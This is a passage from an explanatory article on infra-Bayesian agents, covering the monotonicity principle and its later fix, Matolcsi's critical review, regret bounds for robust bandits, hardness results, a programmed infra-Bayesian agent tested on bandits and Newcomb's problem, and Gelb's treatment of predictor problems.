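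3. An ice cream is good, so the agent assumes that no copies of this child enjoying this ice cream exist anywhere else. The ice cream keeps its full value.
4. The agent accepts the bargain.

If badness grows like the square root of N, for instance, the first victim adds 1. When a trillion copies already exist, the next one adds 0.0000005. If badness grows in proportion to N, every victim adds 1 and the argument fails. A Bayesian with the same moral view can also refuse the bargain, because it has no reason to expect more hidden copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

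The argument does not apply to the agents described so far. Their loss depends only on what they do and observe, so events inside a quark don't affect it unless the agent observes their effects. But most people care about suffering they will never see, and the argument applies to an agent that shares this concern. A law limiting the number of hidden copies would block the argument, just as a law can limit the risk of a stroke, but the agent would have trouble learning such a law. Kosoy has noted that in the physicalist theory an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that one is not.

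Kosoy accepted that the principle was a serious problem. Her best answer at the time was that the available universe is probably finite, so an agent that fills part of it with suffering gives up the chance to fill that part with happiness. Matolcsi replied that such an agent would still enslave everyone on Earth if this helped it reach a slightly larger part of the universe, and that it might even create torture chambers for the valuable experience of rescuing people from them.

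The physicalist theory no longer implies the principle. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics Kosoy devised, changes the *bridge transform*, the step that turns beliefs about physics and computation into beliefs about which computations are running. In the old version, every resulting hypothesis included the possibility that all computations were running. Murphy could always choose that possibility, and then nothing the agent did could add suffering. The new version keeps only the possibilities in which no more computations run than the agent's beliefs about physics require, and adds whatever is needed for consistency. A hypothesis can now rule out that a given program is running, so the agent can count the program's running as a loss.

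In effect, the new definition limits Murphy's power over what the agent can't see. Oddly, if an agent's beliefs leave every combination of physics and computation open, the new transform turns this complete ignorance into confidence that the two have no connection. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Physicalist agents don't yet have a suitable definition of regret, so there is no guarantee about how they would behave after learning. The change removes the principle from the definitions, but Kosoy's point about what an agent can learn still stands.

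### A critical review and a reply

Two months before his argument about monotonicity, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of the whole approach, based on a three-and-a-half-month research fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor. He expected to find theorems behind the imposing mathematics and found mainly definitions and conjectures. He rarely found a concrete property that researchers had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and could not prove for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected utility under Solomonoff's prior. He did not blame Kosoy, since the problems are hard and only two people had worked on them for a few years. He advised newcomers to try to solve the problems in their own way before studying Kosoy's approach.

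Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help anyone manage a real one. Napoleon had goals, changed his mind when he saw new evidence, and perhaps planned for the worst. Matolcsi asked whether British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements any better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making. He expects the first very powerful AI systems to be about as far from any ideal model as Napoleon was.

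The review quotes Kosoy's general answer to objections like his. She said that her defences of the physicalist theory might all turn out to be wrong, but that with understanding still so shallow, working out the mathematics is usually a better way forward than philosophical argument. In the discussion that followed, she also gave an example of what the theory adds. In some repeated games against a predictor, a classical reinforcement learner fails to converge to the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably does if the game is *pseudocausal*. This means roughly that nothing depends on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of occurring. She considers this condition fair because a learner that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis.

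That is a concrete advantage of the kind Matolcsi was looking for, and he had praised the theory's handling of such games. But Kosoy described it as a standard for agents to meet, not an algorithm. She added that an algorithm could meet the standard merely by trying one policy after another, without exploiting regularities in the world, which is the point.

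## How fast partial laws can be learned: robust bandits

An agent that tries its actions one by one needs more time the more actions it has, and in many problems the actions form a continuum. In those problems, an agent can do well only by using regularities that connect one action with another. In her master's thesis, Kosoy proved how quickly an agent can learn these regularities when nothing carries over from one round to the next. She called such problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits. They are the infra-bandits of the stove example, except that there can be infinitely many actions, which this literature calls arms.

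The game is the one already described for the stove: the learner picks an arm without knowing the true law, and Murphy answers with any distribution that the law allows. The learner does know what reward each outcome brings. These papers count rewards instead of losses, so an arm's worst case is now its lowest expected reward. Let V be the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true law. Over T rounds,

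regret = T × V − expected total reward

Someone who knew the law, but not which permitted distribution Murphy would choose, could guarantee at most V per round. Regret is the learner's total shortfall from that guarantee over T rounds. All rounds count equally, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than T. If regret is √T, for example, it rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while the average shortfall per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

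### One constraint on a disc

Suppose that each outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and that the reward is y₁ + y₂. An arm is a number x between −1 and 1. Under the true law, the expected value of y₁ is 0.5x, while y₂ can be anything that keeps the point inside the disc. Murphy does most harm by choosing the lowest point of the disc that has the required y₁, so the worst-case reward of arm x is

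v(x) = 0.5x − √(1 − 0.25x²)

| Arm x | Expected y₁ | Possible expected y₂ | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.87 to 0.87 | −1.37 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.87 to 0.87 | −0.37 |

The best arm is x = 1, and V is about −0.37. Compared with x = 0, this arm raises y₁ by 0.5 and leaves Murphy less room to lower y₂. To find the best arm, the learner needs only the constraint that links the arm to y₁, not a model of y₂, which may depend on the weather or on everything the learner has done so far.

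### Competing with the best arm in hindsight

The usual approach to a world outside the hypothesis class is *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims for a learner that does nearly as well as the best policy in some class. For bandits, the class might contain every policy that always plays a single arm. Kosoy and Pathak point out that such guarantees are easy to prove impossible for infinite classes.

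The disc shows why. Suppose Murphy picks one arm at random from the continuum and, in every round, sets y₂ to 0.8 on that arm and to its lowest possible value on all the others. That arm earns at least 0.3 per round. The learner will almost certainly never try it, so in every round it earns at most −0.37, at least 0.67 less than the best arm. Yet a learner that always plays x = 1 has no regret by the robust standard.

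A finite policy class doesn't help much if it is large, because the agnostic bound grows with the square root of its size. With a million arms and rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of √(1,000,000 × T) guarantees nothing for the first million rounds, because it is at least T, the largest possible regret in T rounds. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must be exponential in the horizon.

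The robust benchmark is weaker and so easier to meet, and a learner can meet it while ignoring the secret arm forever. Unlike agnostic learning, it also requires some law in the class to be true.

Kosoy illustrates the use of the weaker standard with a city setting its traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(g + r) and then waits r/2 seconds on average. With 30 seconds of each, the average wait over all drivers is 7.5 seconds. Under the law, the residents make a fixed expected number of trips in total and the crossing road carries a fixed expected amount of traffic, but the city doesn't know either number. The law doesn't specify how the residents divide their trips between beach and cinema,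 which may depend on the weather, the films on show, or the lights themselves.

A slight change to the lights might send everyone to the other road, so the city can't use the standard agnostic methods for infinitely many arms, which require the reward in each round to vary regularly with the arm, for example linearly. In the worst case, all the residents take whichever road has the longer wait, so the city can do no better than to give both crossings the same timings. To choose those timings, it has to learn about two numbers but doesn't have to forecast where the residents will go.

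### How the learner finds the constraint

Kosoy and Pathak describe a learning method for laws that, like the one on the disc, consist of linear equations linking the arm to the expected outcome. The learner knows that the law has this form but not the coefficients. It plays in blocks of n rounds, with a single arm in each block, and keeps a set of the average outcomes that it thinks each arm can produce. The set starts out practically empty. In each block, the learner does the following:

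1. If the set contains no outcome for some arm, it plays that arm.
2. Otherwise it finds the lowest reward in the set for each arm, and plays the arm for which this is highest.
3. At the end of the block, it averages the n outcomes. If the average lies outside the set, it enlarges the set to include the average and whatever else follows from it by linearity. If not, it leaves the set alone.

Suppose for the moment that the averages contain no noise. On the disc, the first blocks might go like this:

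| Block | Arm | Average outcome | Reward per round | Outcomes in the set for arm x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) for x = 0, none for other arms |
| 2 | 1 | (0.5, −0.8) | −0.3 | (0.5x, −0.8x) |
| 3 | −1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.37 | y₁ = 0.5x with any y₂ |
| 4 | 1 | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.37 | no change |

After two blocks, the learner has drawn a straight line through its two observations. On that line arm x earns −0.3x, so arm −1 looks best, with a reward of 0.3. But Murphy has chosen the outcomes to mislead the learner, whose regret in the third block is 1 per round. Murphy can mislead the learner this way only once, because the third average shows that y₂ is free. The learner now knows the whole constraint and plays x = 1 from then on.

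Murphy could instead have kept the average at (−0.5, 0.8) whenever the learner played arm −1. The learner would then have stayed with that arm, earning 0.3 per round, well above V, and never found out how bad the arm can be. As with the stove, outcomes that Murphy never uses do not harm the learner.

The same reasoning works in general. The set contains only averages that Murphy can produce, so the lowest reward in the set for any arm is at least as high as that arm's true worst case. For the arm that looks best, this lowest reward is therefore at least V. If the average outcome lies inside the set, the learner has earned at least that much. If it lies outside, the learner may have earned less than V, but it then enlarges the set, which it can't do often. In the disc example, the combinations of x, y₁ and y₂ that satisfy the constraint form a plane, and three points determine a plane, so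 three enlargements are enough.

When outcomes are noisy, the average of n of them is typically off by about 1/√n, so no single average can establish a new direction with certainty. Kosoy and Pathak therefore represent the learner's set by an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball and stretches towards each surprising average. It always stays within about 1/√n of the combinations the true law allows. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only like log n.

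A block that stretches the ellipsoid may cost a regret proportional to n. Any other block costs about 1/√n per round. The total is therefore about

n log n + T/√n

and choosing n close to T^(2/3) makes both terms about T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret on the order of 10,000.

The learner can do better by ending some blocks early. If an arm was expected to earn 0.3 and has been earning −1.37, the learner can tell that something is wrong without playing 10,000 rounds. The faster method replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows the further an outcome lies outside the well-explored region. The learner ends a block as soon as the penalty for the average outcome so far, multiplied by the number of rounds in the block, reaches a threshold. Large surprises then end a block quickly, and small ones add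 little regret while they last. The number of blocks grows like log T, each adds a regret of about √T, and the remaining regret is about 1/√T per round. Total regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

No learner can improve on this order for the whole class, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, where each arm has a fixed expected reward that depends linearly on the arm. Any learner's worst-case regret on linear bandits is known to grow at least like √T.

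The constants in Kosoy and Pathak's explicit bound are large. For the disc, the bound stays above T until T reaches several trillion. Even a learner that played arm −1 in every round would have regret of at most T, so the bound is uninformative until then. Bounds of this kind are often very loose, and the method may do far better in practice, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

### What the 2024 bounds depend on

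Kosoy's thesis reached the order √T first, for a wider class of laws and with a method that works in the opposite direction. Her learner starts with all the laws in its class and removes those that the data make implausible. It picks the remaining law with the highest worst-case reward and plays that law's best arm, until the average outcome lets it narrow down the set substantially. Leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T, her bound on regret is

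(R / S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T

Z is the dimension of the space that describes the laws, and W is the number of independent linear conditions that a law imposes. The number of arms doesn't appear and can be infinite.

S measures how sharply the constraint cuts through the edge of the outcome space. On the disc, an expected y₁ of 0.5 lets y₂ fall to −0.866, and 0.51 lets it fall to −0.860, so a small mistake about the law leads to a small mistake about the worst case. If the law were y₁ = x instead, the line of permitted outcomes at x = 1 would only touch the disc at (1, 0), so y₂ would have to be 0. An expected y₁ of 0.99 would let y₂ fall to −0.14, so an error of 0.01 about the law would lead to an error of 0.14 about y₂. S is 0.87 for the original law and zero for this one.

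R is large when, at a given arm, some changes in the law's unknown parameters affect the constraint far more than others do. Kosoy shows that a better proof could not remove either quantity from the regret bound. In one of her examples, R can grow as fast as T^(3/2), and regret must then grow in proportion to T.

Her conditions also exclude many laws that look simple. A law may restrict only the expected outcome, and only through equations, so "Touching the stove burns with a probability of at least 0.9" is excluded because it is an inequality. With only two actions, a learner can still achieve low robust regret under such a law. The best action under the law earns at least V on average in every round, so a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight also has low robust regret. A standard algorithm called Exp3 does this for any finite number of actions.

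With a continuum of arms, inequalities can be very hard to learn. Kosoy constructs laws that come ever closer to a single inequality, with arms on a sphere in D dimensions, and shows that regret grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)). This is T^0.9 for D = 21, and the exponent approaches 1 as D grows. Each of these laws has only about D unknown parameters, so a law can be hard to learn even when its description is short.

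Her learner's regret can grow like log T instead of √T if wrong laws are easy to tell from the true one. Suppose a wrong law looks at least as good as the true one but recommends an arm that isn't optimal. The average outcomes that the two laws allow for this arm must always differ by at least some gap g. Some repeated games with unknown payoffs meet this condition. But the bound also contains the product of the two players' numbers of options, raised to the power 17/3. With three options each, this factor is about 250,000, so the bound is useful only for extremely long games.

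Kosoy lists further gaps in the thesis. The learner needs T in advance to set its parameters, the bound covers expected regret but not how often regret is much higher, and the analysis leaves out computing time.

### When a decision lasts a whole episode

A household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may react to what it did yesterday. Appel and Kosoy give this as an example of a problem their wider theory is meant to handle. The rounds are still separate, but the "arm" may now be a policy for a whole episode of many steps, and the "outcome" is everything that happens during it. Episodic reinforcement learning thus becomes a kind of robust bandit.

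Their central quantity measures how much reward a learner may be missing because it can't tell certain laws apart. For a given estimate of the environment and a given mixture of actions, some laws in the class fit the estimate to within a tolerance ε, as far as those actions would reveal. The quantity is roughly the most reward the learner could be giving up under such laws if it chose the best mixture. A law fits if the estimate lies almost inside the law's credal set. The estimate doesn't have to match the whole set, for the same reason that the learner on the disc didn't need to discover outcomes that Murphy never used.

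If this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner has a good enough estimation method, regret grows more slowly than T^c for some exponent c below 1. If the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can achieve this. These results leave the exact rate open. For example, when the quantity shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

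The estimates come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, with one bettor for each law. As in that forecaster, each bettor can win only a limited amount, which limits how often the estimates can contradict a true law. With 1,000 laws, there is a 99 per cent probability that the squared errors add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

The market also needs a bettor who corrects estimates that are too high. Suppose a true law guarantees that an arm earns at least 0.7, and the arm always earns 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 never contradicts the law, so no bettor who represents the law can profit from correcting the estimate, and the learner might overrate the arm forever. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, who always bets that rewards will be lower than the estimate and profits whenever the estimates stay too high.

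For linear bandits with finitely many arms and outcomes, their theory improves the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z, which for ten dimensions means 10 instead of 100. For reinforcement learning, they consider laws with a finite number of visible states, each of which gives a credal set for the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret after T episodes is at most of order

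√(H² S³ A T)

apart from logarithms. They assume a limit on the total reward in an episode. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so theirs is better once T is large enough. How large depends on the problem. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, and after an adjustment for the different assumptions about reward, the new bound is about 632√T and the old one about 34 × T^(2/3), if constants and logarithms are ignored. The new one is then lower only after about 40 million episodes.

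Because each episode starts afresh, these bounds don't cover traps.

### Few rounds, but how much computing?

A learner that needs few rounds may still need an impractical amount of computation to choose each arm. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could match its regret.

Kosoy and Pathak's √T learner runs in polynomial time for one class of laws, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of T and the size of the problem's description. In this class, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball (an interval in one dimension, a disc in two), the reward is linear, and the law consists of linear equations whose solution set is never close to tangent to the outcome ball.

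Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency requires regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times a power of T with exponent less than 1. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would exclude almost nothing, because a slow learner could postpone its long calculations until so many rounds had passed that even an exponential amount of work counted as polynomial in T.

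The hard step is to find the arm whose lowest reward is highest, because this combines a maximum over arms with a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to rewrite the minimum as another maximum. This gives a single maximisation problem with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed.

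Kosoy and Pathak say in their disclosure that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T when given their notes. Language models also drafted the appendix proofs under the authors' direction.

Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner for it would also solve many other problems that are widely thought to have no efficient solution.

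| Arms | Outcomes | Coefficients of the outcome in the law | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Fixed | Yes, regret of order √T |
| Simplex | Ball | Fixed | Yes, using Exp3 on the corners |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Fixed | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Fixed | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Can depend on the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The row where the outcome set is a simplex matters most for applications, because the possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes always form a simplex. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms. Each month the patient has one of eight combinations of symptoms, so the doctor's laws concern points in a simplex with eight corners. Under the hardness result, no method is likely to stay efficient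 on every problem of this type as the numbers of arm dimensions and outcomes grow, but a case this small may still be tractable.

The proof for a cube of arms uses the geometry of the disc and starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Each point of the graph gets a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, so each corner of the cube is one way to divide the points. A graph with 100 points gives about 10³⁰ corners. The outcome has one coordinate for each line, and the law fixes the expected value of that coordinate at a small multiple of xᵢ − xⱼ, where i and j are the points the line joins. The outcome also has one free coordinate, s, which is the reward. Each line between the groups moves the outcome further from the centre of the ball, which leaves Murphy less room to lower s. The arm with the best worst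 case is therefore the best division of the graph.

In this proof, the learner could know the law completely and still be unable to find the best arm. Learning is at least as hard, because anyone who knew the law could run an efficient learner against a simulated Murphy and see which arms it came to choose. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm is easy once the law is known, but learning is hard. A fast planning method therefore doesn't guarantee a fast learner, and they ask what additional help would be enough.

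An efficient algorithm for robust reinforcement learning achieves regret of order √T if the learner can see which move its opponent made. Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes. An agent normally sees the outcome but not which of the permitted distributions it came from.

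## A programmed infra-Bayesian agent

Kosoy and Pathak proved regret bounds for robust bandits but ran no experiments. Another group, Manish Aryal and twelve co-authors, programmed and tested a much simpler agent, which they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. They describe it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent plays bandit games and Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor.

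### Beliefs as a list of corner points

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program only needs enough of them to find the lowest value. If two a-measures differ only in their offsets, the program can drop the one with the larger offset, because it always gives the higher value. It can also drop any a-measure that is a mixture of others, because mixtures never change the worst case. In the problems the program handles, this leaves a finite list of a-measures that determines the whole set, as corners determine a polygon. For a single pull of an arm whose chance of a reward is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the list has two entries, one for 0.3 and one for 0.7.

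The list of corners doesn't grow when the agent observes something. The update is linear, so it turns a mixture of two points into a mixture of the updated points.

The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under another. If the uncertainty between them is ordinary, the program averages the two, weighted by their prior probabilities, and stores a single point. With equal weights, the arm is worth 0.5. If the uncertainty is Knightian, the program keeps both points without weights and takes the minimum expected payoff, so the arm is worth 0.3. The program can also nest the two operations, for example by averaging within each of two groups of hypotheses and then taking the minimum over the groups.

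Averaging can make the list much longer. To average two hypotheses, the program has to combine every point of one with every point of the other. So averaging ten hypotheses with two points each can produce up to 1,024 points, whereas a Knightian combination of them has at most 20.

At each step, the program computes the worst-case value of each policy on a finite list, which can include randomised policies. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, draws an action from it, and updates on the result.

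With only one point on its list, the program should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving an ordinary Bayesian agent and the infra-Bayesian program the same hypotheses and the same uniform prior. When both used the same random numbers, their choices and regret were identical. This tests the code for averaging and updating, but not the code for Knightian uncertainty.

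### Two arms with known limits

In the first test with Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower limits and always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

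A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as the limits, so Aryal and colleagues use agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. For example, an agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always plays arm 1. Regret in this test is the shortfall from the better arm in the actual environment, not regret under a law.

| Arm the agent always plays | Worst actual probabilities (arm 1, arm 2) | Regret per step |
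|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 (infra-Bayesian) | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Arm 1 (Bayesian with an unlucky prior) | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5 |

The simulation runs each agent's worst case once, and the result follows from the limits alone. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose arm 2.

The agent maximises its worst-case reward, but the paper scores it on worst-case regret. The two standards agree here because the range for arm 2 is the range for arm 1 shifted up by 0.1. They would disagree if the ranges were 0.35 to 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.5 for arm 2. The agent would still play arm 2, and its regret could reach 0.5 per step, compared with at most 0.15 for arm 1. Kosoy nevertheless opposes minimising worst-case regret directly. In a comment on *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's series, she says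 that it doesn't work very well with learning.

The programmed agent does not learn in this test either. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, which Aryal and colleagues consider correct because an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive to lower its reward later. But an agent can learn from experience and still be protected against such an adversary. Over a long run, the Exp3 algorithm nearly matches the best fixed arm, so it would average close to 0.7 if arm 1 kept giving that average reward, and still close to 0.4 or better against any adversary that stayed within the limits. The paper doesn't include such an algorithm in its comparison.

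### An arm that may hide a catastrophe

In the second bandit experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The paper calls this arm a trap, but the game continues after this loss, so the agent can recover.

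The reported regret figures imply a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 steps. The trapped arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 and the other arm's is 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret.

The experiment compares three kinds of agent, which all start with even odds on which arm is better. A greedy Bayesian plays the arm with the highest expected reward. A Bayesian that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. Both Bayesians also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky and plays the arm with the highest worst-case value.

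| True chance that the world is risky | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
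| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The paper doesn't state the number of runs. All the catastrophe rates are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 runs per row.

The infra-Bayesian agent does well in risky worlds because it avoids whichever arm seems better. If its first pull gives a reward of 1, the probability that this arm is the better one rises to 70 per cent. In a risky world, the arm's expected value is then 0.7 × (−9.3) + 0.3 × 0.3 = −6.42, and the other arm's is −2.58. The agent judges each arm by its lowest expected value, which here comes from the risky case, so it switches to the other arm.

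It does the same in a safe world, where its median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40. This corresponds to playing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 steps. The greedy Bayesian with the correct prior has a median regret of 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that Knightian uncertainty causes this extra regret in a mostly safe setting.

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in risky worlds depends on the extreme prior the experiment gives its rivals. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better, and thinks the world is risky with probability r, values that arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the better arm whenever r is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian that began with even odds on the world being safe or risky would make almost the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent throughout the 100 steps. The experiment does not include this Bayesian, although even odds are a common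 choice for an agent that knows nothing about the risk.

The experiment also doesn't test the problem that motivated infra-Bayesianism, which is that the world may be too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe. Here the true environment is always among the Bayesian's hypotheses, and a single reward of −1,000 is enough to show it that the world is risky. The Bayesian fails because its prior is badly wrong and the game is short. The figures fit a Bayesian that keeps playing the trapped arm until it receives that reward, since the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 per cent, close to the reported 65 per cent.

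The designers also programmed the infra-Bayesian agent with Knightian uncertainty about the same question on which they misled the Bayesian agent. If the prior over which arm is better had been wrong instead, both agents would have made the same error. The experiment supports the limited claim that leaving a risk open is safer than confidently dismissing it. It also clearly measures how much worse an agent does by leaving the risk open when the risk is absent.

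### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would leave the transparent one. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is reliable, players who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, and players who take both usually get $1,000.

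The program plays with rewards of 1 and 10 instead. Let p be the probability with which its policy takes only the opaque box ("one-boxes"), and a the predictor's accuracy. The predictor sees the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability ap + (1 − a)(1 − p). The expected reward of the policy is therefore

11 − 10a + p(20a − 11)

This increases with p if a is above 0.55, so the best policy is to always one-box. Below 0.55, the best policy is to always take both boxes. With a = 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and taking both boxes is worth 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

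The agent had nothing to learn, though, because the program already contained the rewards and the predictor's accuracy. The problem in this form also involves no Knightian uncertainty, so the agent succeeds because it evaluates whole policies, not because it uses the worst-case rule. Any program that maximised the formula above would do equally well.

The comparison with other decision rules is theoretical rather than experimental. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already in them. With a perfect predictor, this earns 1 instead of 10. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing and earns the same as the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal and colleagues object that it recommends this for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems.

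Ordinary learning programs can also learn to one-box in some versions of the game. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen tested a version in which an underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction is right and 4,000 if it is wrong, while not repairing costs 3,000 if it is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing and costs less on average if the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time. In results averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 steps, two standard learning methods learned to repair when the predictor's accuracy was high and not to repair when it was low. Near 75 per cent, one of them chose more or less at random.

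These learners succeed because the prediction matches the robot's actual choice with a fixed probability, so the average loss from each action reflects the predictor's accuracy. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the predictor sees only the policy, so when a learner that usually one-boxes occasionally takes both boxes, the opaque box is usually full and the trial earns 11 instead of 10. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, and a theorem by Bell and colleagues shows that a learner that estimates the value of each action can't converge to it. A simulation of such a learner would have been a fairer test of the claim in the paper's title than the argument about causal decision theory.

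### A law that rules out wrong predictions

Gelb's post shows how an infra-Bayesian agent could learn to one-box without starting from the formula. The law leaves completely open which policy the predictor, Omega, expects, but requires that Omega never be wrong. The law's hidden state records the policy Omega predicted and the agent's observations so far. Murphy chooses the prediction. If the agent then acts differently from the prediction, that history gets zero probability, and the missing probability counts as the probability of a logical contradiction.

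The total probability can therefore be less than 1, which an ordinary credal set doesn't allow. Since a history with zero probability adds nothing to the expected loss, Murphy gains nothing by choosing a prediction that the agent will contradict. With a loss of 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000, the calculation is short:

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts one-boxing | Omega predicts both boxes | Worst case |
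|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

A learner with this law in its class can have low regret over many rounds only by converging to one-boxing. One could fairly object that, for this problem, the law merely rules out the wrong predictions by hand, because the post notes that the law is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box. A Bayesian that considered this environment possible could also learn to one-box.

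The infra-Bayesian rule and evidential decision theory also recommend different actions in a second problem. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, may send a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it if and only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. This owner receives the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. These are also the worst-case average losses under the law, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

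The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can choose the prediction that it would take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. Under the law, the agent expects an empty box whatever it plans to do with a full one, so it has no reason to plan to one-box, although that plan is worth $1 million in the actual problem.

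Noise can fix this. Suppose Omega has a 1 per cent chance of filling the box even when it predicts that the agent would take both. The agent then occasionally sees a full box, and if it one-boxes, it contradicts the prediction. The chance that Murphy can maintain the false prediction for 500 rounds without a contradiction is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. With enough rounds, one-boxing on a full box becomes the best policy under the law. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* proves that if a problem is pseudocausal, policies that are optimal under such a law in the long run are also optimal in the actual problem. The transparent version without noise is not pseudocausal because the best policy differs from a worse one only in a situation that never arises under the worse one.

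### From single choices to sequences

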